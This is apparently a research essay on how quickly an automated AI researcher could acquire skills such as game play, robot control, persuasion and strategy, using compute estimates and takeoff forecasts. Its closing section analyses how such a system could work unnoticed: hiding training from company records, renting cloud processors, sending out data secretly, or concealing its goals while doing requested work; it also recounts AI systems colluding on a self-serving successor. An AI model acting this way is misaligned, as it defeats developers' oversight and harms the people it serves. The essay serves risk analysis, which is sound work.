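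Processors rarely reach their peak speed, because they wait for data and for each other. If they average a third of that speed, a run takes three times as many hours as this conversion gives.

By the same method, training AlphaFold 2 took at most about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepMind trained it for about eleven days (950,400 seconds) on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, and each core can do about 5.25 × 10¹³ operations a second. The product of these three numbers is an upper limit because it assumes peak speed throughout. The table adds Epoch AI's estimates for AlphaZero, OpenAI Five (which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019) and two recent robot models.

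| System | Skill | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Board games | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 31 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicting protein shapes | Up to 6.4 × 10²¹ | 1,800 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC (Meta) | Robot control | 2.3 × 10²² | 6,400 |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 6.7 × 10²² | 19,000 |
| Helix (Figure AI) | Robot control | 8.8 × 10²² | 24,000 |
| Grok 4, reinforcement learning only | Reasoning in text | About 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 69 million |

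The last row assumes that reinforcement learning took half of Grok 4's compute, as a chart in xAI's launch video suggested.

The figure for AlphaZero looks too low. Epoch AI lists 5,064 chips for it, so each chip would have done only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Even at a modest 10¹³ operations a second, that takes about 36 minutes, but the chess training lasted around nine hours. The estimate probably leaves out most of the games the program played against itself. Two earlier DeepMind Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are a safer guide. Epoch AI identifies them as the first models of any kind to use more than 10²³ FLOP, or about 28,000 H100-hours.

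Even so, each specialist in the table took less than 0.02% as much compute as Grok 4, a leading language model. If experiments multiply OpenAI Five's compute by ten, to 6.7 × 10²³, Grok 4's compute would be enough for about 750 such projects. Epoch AI says that compute doesn't seem to be what limits robot manipulation, since the largest manipulation models typically use about 1% as much as frontier models in other fields. That is consistent with the shortage of robot data.

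These cases had a reliable score or a large archive of examples. An AI negotiator would be harder to build with little computing power, because it needs to understand language and people before it can learn to bargain. Its builder would probably start from a large language model and add reinforcement learning, whose computing needs grow less favourably.

### Why reinforcement learning gets expensive

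In pre-training, a model learns something from almost every token of text. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, it may write 20,000 tokens and receive a single result. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in that result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

An attempt graded only pass or fail gives at most 1 bit of information when the chance of success is one half, 0.14 bits when it is 2%, and 0.02 bits when it is 0.2%. A system therefore learns least per attempt in its weakest domains.

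In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much extra compute improves performance by comparing two charts of mathematics competition scores from OpenAI's launch of o1, its first reasoning model. One chart varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies inference, the compute a finished model uses on each answer. Multiplying inference by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain.

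On a logarithmic scale, performance rises half as steeply with reinforcement learning compute as with inference compute, so the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. Multiplying reinforcement learning compute by r therefore helps about as much as multiplying inference by √r. A 10-fold increase in training is equivalent to about three times as much inference, and a 10,000-fold increase is equivalent to 100 times as much. Ord found the same pattern in later models. OpenAI's o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two other tests, as one would expect if GPT-5 had ten times the reinforcement learning.

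Early increases in reinforcement learning compute added little to the total because the starting amount was tiny. Suppose reinforcement learning uses x times as much compute as pre-training, so that the total is proportional to 1 + x. Going from x = 0.01 to x = 0.1 raises the total by only 9%, but going from x = 1 to x = 10 multiplies it by 5.5, from 2 to 11. Ord thinks Grok 4 had reached x = 1.

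He also estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to produce a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which needed about 100 times more pre-training. Earlier estimates equate that with roughly 1,000 times more inference, which by his square-root rule would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, this would require five new data centres for every processor in the existing one, and five years of the world's electricity to run them.

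Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts parts of this argument but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also steepen the curve. In a smaller study that Epoch AI cites, one method gained more than twice as much as a standard one for the same increase in compute. OpenAI also had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost. These objections weaken Ord's exact numbers more than his general point, since even with a curve twice as steep, his million-fold increase would still be a thousand-fold one.

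Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks that it could not do however long it thought. This matters for self-provisioning because a system that has no idea how to negotiate won't work it out by thinking for longer.

A new specialist also starts with far less compute than Grok 4 used. Grok 4's reinforcement learning took about seven million times the compute of a ten-hour run on one H100. That range has room for one of Ord's million-fold increases, though nobody knows whether his rule holds for such small runs or for skills other than mathematics and coding. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance depends on compute. They fitted S-shaped curves, on which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. If a good researcher can predict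 such curves from small runs, they could abandon a weak method early, which would lower n × e. But the study used more than 130 times the compute of InnovationEval, so finding out how to train well can also take a lot of compute.

### When a teacher is available

Distillation avoids much of this computation. If a weak model succeeds at a task in 2% of its attempts and a stronger teacher succeeds in 50%, the weak model needs 50 attempts on average to produce one good example, and the teacher needs two. The teacher may be larger and use more compute per attempt, but it would have to use 25 times as much to lose this advantage.

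Epoch AI lists distillation as one reason the cost of a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on the mathematics test FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens cost more, so the cost fell about threefold.

If no model has a skill yet, the system can't distill it from another model and has to supply the computing power for the original training itself. According to Epoch AI, heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. A model below some size may also be too small to be a capable general agent, no matter which model it was distilled from.

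### Can more researchers replace experiments?

As Aschenbrenner noted, many copies of an automated researcher would have to share the same processors for their experiments. How much the copies would help depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments or whether some ideas are impossible to judge without a large run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the question with a formula for research effort F:

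F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for research, L is labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is above 1, more labour alone can raise research effort without limit, but when σ is below 1, research effort has a limit that only more compute can raise.

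The table shows what happens if labour grows 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. It uses γ = 0.5 and starts with both inputs at 1.

| σ | Research effort multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.61 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 330 |

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a value of 1 for scientific research in general and tested what would change if it were lower. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI companies. A company that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per researcher as compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and the strength of this response reveals σ:

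ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two looked easy to substitute for each other.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Perhaps what researchers need is a certain number of experiments close to the size of the leading models. They wrote that number as

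E = x × K/T

where T is the compute used for training and x measures how well results from small experiments carry over to large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two results conflict because a unit of compute became much cheaper over the decade, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

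The two estimates still conflicted in several checks. When Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind's data, which had the most reliable wages, the estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the higher estimate fell from above 1 to 0.89. That is still within about one standard error of 1.

The data on compute are also weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is nearly the reverse, with final runs taking only about a tenth of the total. The error would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be distorted. The lower one could be affected most, because a fixed ratio implies that the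 number of frontier experiments never changed.

Later work has not resolved the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and doubt that anyone yet knows the right formula. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a baseline of 0.61 and a range of 0 to 0.83. This draws on estimates of how labour and capital replace each other in the wider economy, not on a new measurement of AI research.

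The more pessimistic estimate may matter less for narrow specialists, because it describes companies whose research had to keep up with ever larger models. If the final run takes 10 GPU-hours, 3,000 GPU-hours are enough for 300 full-size experiments, which gives researchers plenty of results to learn from. For a skill that needs a model as large as Grok 4, even one full-size test takes an enormous amount of computing power. A superhuman researcher might also raise x by predicting the results of large runs from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so their estimates can't show how much that would help.

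### One laboratory's processors

Grok 4 was trained on 200,000 processors. If they were all H100s running at a third of peak speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. The next table compares this cluster with smaller shares of it. Each budget is ten times the computing used in the final run, to allow for experiments, and leaves out the computing needed to run the agents. The times assume that the work divides perfectly among the processors, which is unrealistic for the shortest times.

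| Project | 200,000 processors | 2,000 (1%) | 20 (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of AlphaFold 2 | 16 minutes | 1 day | 111 days |
| Size of OpenAI Five | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| Size of Grok 4's reinforcement learning | 1.2 years | 120 years | 12,000 years |

A laboratory could therefore build many narrow specialists for a small fraction of its compute budget. Repeating the OpenAI Five project would take about 560,000 H100-hours if the chips ran at a third of peak speed, which would cost roughly $1.5 million at the rental prices in PostTrainBench. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. A system with 1% of the cluster could also train several such specialists. A system with 20 processors would be limited to small models, short training runs and skills it could copy from a teacher. None of the smaller shares would be enough for a skill that needs as much reinforcement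 learning as Grok 4 received.

A fixed share of the available computing power amounts to more computing power over time, because the total is growing. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

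Better algorithms also reduce the compute a system needs, though perhaps by less at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that progress in pre-training methods has cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Over three years, that is a 16-fold saving against a 3.4-fold one. In the extreme case, a system with few processors would gain nothing from a method designed for many. But companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. A system confined to 20 processors would have a reason to look for methods that work well at that scale.

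## How long it would take, and whether rivals would catch up

A system with plenty of processors could think faster or run more copies of itself, so it could write code, design experiments and read results in less time. But it couldn't make a robot's gripper move much faster, or shorten a nine-minute conversation with a volunteer.

Money can shorten some of these waits. Ten robots can do in 100 hours the practice that takes one robot 1,000, and a thousand volunteers can talk to a model on the same afternoon. Money doesn't help when each step has to start from the result of the one before. If a model learns to persuade people in six rounds, and the system measures the effect of each round a month after the conversations, the project takes at least six months, however many volunteers take part. Laboratory work has similar delays, because cells and crystals take time to grow. A better chip design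 doesn't help until factories have produced the chips in quantity, which is why Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software when they forecast the speed of automated research.

Training runs also have to follow one another when each model helps to build the next, but research skill can shorten each run. If better methods train the same model with a tenth of the compute, a 90-day run takes nine days on the same processors. The system can instead use some or all of the saved compute to train a better model, but the run will then take longer than nine days.

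### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computer's work brings limited gains if the rest stays slow. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. If a system speeds up a share p of the calendar time by a factor s, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A project might take 200 days, with 160 spent on planning, coding and analysis and 40 on trials with people. A system that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the 160 days to 1.6, but the trials would still take 40. The total would fall to 41.6 days, making the project about 4.8 times faster. If trials took only 10 of the 200 days, the total would fall to 11.9 days, about 17 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would raise these speedups only to 5 and 20 times. Once thinking is fast, the system gains most by finding ways to run fewer or shorter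 trials.

### Adding agents

The gains from extra agents shrank quickly in the robot experiments of Xiao and colleagues. On the block-pushing task, going from one agent and robot to eight cut the time from about five hours to two, a speed-up of 2.5. Amdahl's law gives that figure if about 69% of the work can be divided among the agents, in which case no number of robots would bring the time below about an hour and a half. On the pin task, the time fell from more than 90 minutes to about 40, and the same calculation gives a minimum of roughly half an hour. The fit is rough, since it predicts 2.4 hours for four robots on the block task and the trial took about three.

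Much of the lost time came from robots standing idle while the agents read logs, wrote code, fixed bugs or waited for the language model to respond. A faster and better researcher could remove a good part of this delay, so these floors apply to the agents of mid-2026, not the imagined system.

Agents also waste effort when they don't coordinate. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that share their results while improving a model's training. In a control version, six agents worked without seeing one another's results. Five of them soon discovered that halving the batch size (the amount of data a model processes before each update) helped. They spent about a third of their experiments on duplicates. A shared record of results prevents most of this. Copies of one model may still tend to have the same ideas, which is a reason to expect less from a million copies than from a million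 different researchers.

### Published forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for AI 2027 is the most explicit published estimate of how long the whole process would take. For each step between their milestones, they estimate how many years human researchers would need without AI help or any increase in training compute, and then how much AI would speed up the research at the start and end of the step.

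| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

All the figures are medians. If Y is the human-only time and the speed-up grows exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as the work proceeds, the calendar time is

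T = Y / ln(m₂/m₁) × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂)

For the middle row, this gives 19/2.3 × (0.04 − 0.004), or about 0.3 years. The median dates for a superhuman AI researcher (July 2027) and for superintelligence (April 2028) are nine months apart rather than 0.3 years, because the medians of such lopsided distributions can't simply be added. The 80% range for the 19 years runs from 2.3 to 380, and the range for the final date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

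The 25-fold speed-up comes partly from informal surveys, in which a few AI safety researchers and the respondents to a Twitter poll estimated how their work would change with ten times more or less compute. From this, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers who think 30 times faster on the same processors would make progress only about seven times faster. They then adjusted for the researchers being more numerous, better and less varied. They also tried multiplying together a factor for every benefit of automated researchers, but set aside the result, 417, as too high.

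Almost all skills outside AI research fall in the last row, which covers about two months in the median case. A system that measured persuasion a month after each conversation could complete at most two rounds in that time. The median is therefore plausible for persuasion only if the skill transfers directly or a quicker measurement is good enough.

The speed of the earlier steps depends on a returns parameter, r, the number of times research ability doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that automating the median researcher at a leading company takes effort worth ten years of human work, and that matching the best researcher takes five more. Going from ten years to fifteen is 0.58 of a doubling in effort, and they estimate that it raises progress about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. If r is above 1, the AI researchers improve faster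 than the problems get harder, and each doubling takes less time than the last even on fixed hardware. People call this a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows unless somebody adds compute.

Tom Davidson, who has modelled the same process in detail, estimated r at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland. His estimates differ from theirs partly because they measure different things. Davidson mainly measures how much less compute newer methods need to match older results, then doubles the figure to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this allowance is too small, because an old method may never match a new one, however much compute it uses. They base their larger allowance mostly on intuition.

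*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. If so, the first systems to automate AI development fully could build far more advanced ones within months on the same hardware. The two main obstacles it identifies are that fixed compute limits the number of experiments and that training each new generation could take months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, bases its model on the assumption that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. That is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about one factor of ten a year.

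The AI Futures Project has since become less confident of a very fast takeoff. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced r with separate estimates, the most important being how quickly AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the earlier forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take about 13 months at a ratio of 0.7 and nearly nine years at 1.2. The doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations, and growth in compute would shorten the slower cases.

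In that update, Lifland gave a 30% chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three. An automated coder is an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. In the later AXRP interview, his median was two years and his 80th percentile was about ten.

The 2026 revisions moved the expected arrival of an automated coder earlier and lengthened the expected time between later stages. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the median date for an automated coder at mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, who had previously said late 2029, and at mid-2030 for Lifland, who had said early 2032. A second update from the project later that year added the time needed to train a new system on new algorithms, which the model had left out. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters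 also suspected that real research has delays missing from any such model, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and an AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task.

### Bottlenecks

One objection to these forecasts is that, by Amdahl's law, research can't go more than ten times faster if automation can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a project can also get more out of the slow task. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half running them, and automation makes only the choosing almost instant. Amdahl's law allows a twofold speed-up. If the experiments are also better chosen, so that researchers learn three times as much from each one, progress goes six times faster.

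This reply is convincing for AI research, where experiments differ greatly in value. In their survey of eight current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times faster than one whose researchers were all average. The reply is less convincing for skills where each round of testing takes a fixed amount of time. A better persuasion researcher might need three rounds instead of six, but if each round takes a month, the work still takes three months.

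Economists describe the same problem with weak-link models, in which the slowest tasks count most. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks and takes a special average of their outputs. For equally weighted tasks with outputs r₁ to rₙ, the average is

R = [(r₁^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / n]^(1/θ)

With θ = 1, this is the ordinary average, so high productivity at one task makes up for low productivity at another. With θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law. If two tasks both start at 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

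Jones assumes that machines account for a third of research spending and that θ is −1. If every machine became infinitely good, research would go 2.25 times faster. Removing the machines' share of the delay contributes a factor of 1.5, and moving the money they cost to the remaining tasks contributes another 1.5. If AI covered only half of the machine tasks, the gain would be 1.44. The gains are much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. If AI is perfect and people still do a share ρ of today's human tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(⅔ρ)². That is fourfold if AI takes over a quarter of the tasks and 225-fold if it takes over 90%.

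A study that Jones co-wrote estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and got about −1 for the median field, though it looked at differences between people on research teams, not at machines. Jones adds that in economics, a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but understanding of the economy hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

Jones expects very large gains where nearly all the work is thinking, as in mathematics or software design, and modest ones where experiments dominate, as in drug development. By that standard, a strategy game is close to software design, and lasting persuasion is closer to drug development. But Jones measures progress per dollar, while a race depends on progress per month. Waiting a month to ask volunteers whether they still hold an opinion costs almost nothing, so the wait has little effect in a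 model based on spending.

Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that progress in automating AI research should be fairly steady, because every serious AI company is already trying as hard as it can and few easy gains remain. Companies neglect other skills because they don't speed up the next model. Once AI research is automated, companies can turn to those skills, and a teacher or a novelist may then see a more sudden change than a programmer did. Before that, he expects a year or two in which public models are much worse at such work than they could be.

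Paleka's argument applies best to skills that lag only because they have been neglected, and less to long-range strategy, which has no score and no comparable cases. He notes that research taste is hard to train because evidence of whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives late. He also expects the remaining skills to have little to do with one another, so each would need its own data and training. If all the leading companies finish automating research at about the same time, they will turn to the neglected skills together.

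### Estimates for the four skills

No published forecast covers the four example skills separately, so the ranges in the next table are rough estimates based on figures given earlier. They assume a system with superhuman AI research skill, 2,000 processors, tens of millions of dollars and its developer's permission. They also assume each specialist takes ten times the compute of its final training run, and that nothing goes badly wrong.

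| Skill | Limited version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | One day to three weeks, for a board game | Two weeks to three months, for a complex video game |
| Robot assembly | One day to three weeks, for one operation | One to ten years, for general dexterity |
| Persuasion | Available already, for short text conversations with strangers | Six months to three years, for lasting influence |
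| Long-range strategy | One to six months, for plans that win in simulation | Ten years or more, for a proven record |

**Strategy game.** AlphaZero's nine hours of chess training probably took at least 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming each of its 5,064 chips did a modest 10¹³ operations a second. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the harder game of Go, took more than 10²³. On 2,000 processors running at a third of peak speed, a project ten times the size of AlphaZero's chess training would take about seven hours, and one ten times the size of AlphaGo Zero would take about 17 days. Repeating OpenAI Five, the video-game project, would take 12 days. The ranges are wider to allow for false starts and for runs that have to be done one after another.

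**Robot assembly.** Agents have already trained robots on single operations in hours, after people set up the practice environment. If general dexterity takes five million hours of data, ten times as much as Generalist AI used for GEN-1, a thousand robots working 20 hours a day would collect it in 250 days. Collecting Goldberg's figure of 876 million hours would take them 120 years, or 12 years with ten thousand robots. The range assumes that better methods will make that much data unnecessary, which nobody has shown.

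**Persuasion.** Six rounds take half a year if each needs a one-month wait, and two and a half years if each needs a five-month wait. The number of volunteers is less of an obstacle. If the £100,000 of conversations described earlier had to grow 46-fold to detect the weaker lasting effect, each round would cost about £4.6 million. An early measurement that reliably predicted the later one would shorten the rounds, but the system would need at least one full wait to find out whether the prediction was reliable.

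To learn long-range strategy, a system could start 100 small ventures at once and compare two approaches after a year. Three rounds would take three years and would teach it about decisions that show results within a year. For decisions that take five years to show results, three rounds would take 15 years. The system could act on a strategy trained in simulation much earlier, but without knowing how good the strategy was.

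A goal that requires several of these skills has to wait for the slowest of them, unless the system can do without it.

### The lead over rivals

Suppose one company's system reaches superhuman AI research skill L months before any rival's, and a specialist takes T months to build. If T is shorter than L, the leader finishes the specialist before any rival's system reaches that level of research skill. If T is longer, rivals can start building their own while the leader is still working, but the leader still finishes first if both take the same time. A longer T does give others more time to notice, steal the work, buy more robots or prepare a defence.

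Current leads are measured in months. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis that puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo doubts that any company will have as large a lead as the fictional leading company in AI 2027. Even in that scenario, China's main project closes most of the gap by stealing the leader's model parameters, and from then on is only a few months behind.

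With a seven-month lead, the system could probably finish building a game-playing specialist, a single robot skill and perhaps a hacking specialist before rivals started. General dexterity, lasting influence and proven strategic skill would take longer than seven months by most of the estimates above.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a project's chance of gaining a decisive advantage depends on how fast the transition happens. If it takes days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to be going through it at once, and the leader could be out of reach before the next one begins. If it takes decades, many projects would probably go through it together. Faster progress also widens the gap in ability that a given lead produces. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, one seven months behind the other. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is 2^(7/6), or about 2.2, times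 as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 2⁷ = 128 times as capable.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for continuous progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving AI, companies will already be making heavy use of one that is mediocre at it. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this view, no system would ever have the research skill while everyone else had nothing like it. Rivals would have AIs that were only slightly worse at negotiating, hacking and controlling robots, and so would governments and companies that want to defend themselves.

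Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content leads to a similar conclusion. Each project produces at most a small part of the content it uses, so it has to buy or copy the rest, and others can buy or copy from it. If a company sold a specialist AI, its skills would spread quickly, because customers could train their own models on its answers. If the company kept it secret, the skills would spread more slowly, but the AI would earn nothing.

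The record so far favours Christiano and Hanson. Scores on broad measures of ability have risen steadily, several companies have stayed close together, and AI Futures Project's own review found that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, with no sudden jump. But all this evidence comes from before AI systems could do research without people, and Bostrom's argument is about what happens after that. The main disagreement is over the returns parameter. If it is well above 1, a seven-month lead could be enough, at least for skills that don't require long waits. If it is near or below 1, rivals would probably catch up before the slower skills were ready.

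A defender doesn't always need to match the attacker. In hacking, a defender can use an equally good specialist to find holes in its own software, but it has to install the repairs before someone attacks. In persuasion, listeners who hear capable models on both sides may be harder to persuade, though people who hear only one side don't get that protection. A technological lead doesn't always give control either. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and didn't use them to take over.

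Rivals don't necessarily protect people, either. Lifland says in the AXRP interview that a group, such as two governments or a government and a company, might hold the power to decide the future. In the worse of AI 2027's two endings, the American and Chinese systems both have unintended goals, and they agree on a joint successor that looks like a peace treaty but serves the two systems. Having several competing systems is reassuring only if at least one of the stronger ones works for people.

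Governments could also prolong the race. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A shared delay would give defenders time to prepare and the leader much less reason to hurry. It would also leave more time to build skills that depend on slow feedback, unless the rules restricted that too.

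### Working unnoticed, or without the developer's processors

The estimates for the four skills are much longer if the system has to hide what it is doing. A run on 2,000 processors would show up in the company's records, so a hidden project might have only a few. Suppose a video-game specialist takes 100 days to build, well within a seven-month lead, and 12 of those days are spent training on 2,000 processors. On 20 processors, the training would take 1,200 days and the whole project about three and a half years, even if nothing else slowed down.

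The system could rent processors instead. Repeating the OpenAI Five project would take about 260 processors for 90 days and cost roughly $1.5 million. A cloud provider might not find such a customer unusual, but the system would need money, an account in somebody's name, and a way to send out data without its developer noticing. Secrecy also rules out most physical trials, because robot laboratories have staff, and it makes large studies with volunteers risky.

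The remaining methods, which need few resources, are writing software, improving its own harness, and training small models on the answers of stronger ones. These take hours or days and work well for skills that some public model already has. The skills easiest for a hidden system to acquire would therefore also be the easiest for its rivals and its developer to acquire. The system would also have little time, since companies replace their leading models every few months and a successor might not share its goals.

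It might do better to build the skills openly. Companies want good negotiators, robot controllers and planning tools, and would probably let a capable AI researcher build them on company processors. The systems in AI 2027 do the research their developers ask for, spread through companies and governments, and wait until 2030, when robots can keep them running without people. They conceal their goals while building skills that people asked for. A system that does this can use its developer's processors and has years to wait for slow results. But during those years people may discover its goals, or a rival's system may do the same work better.
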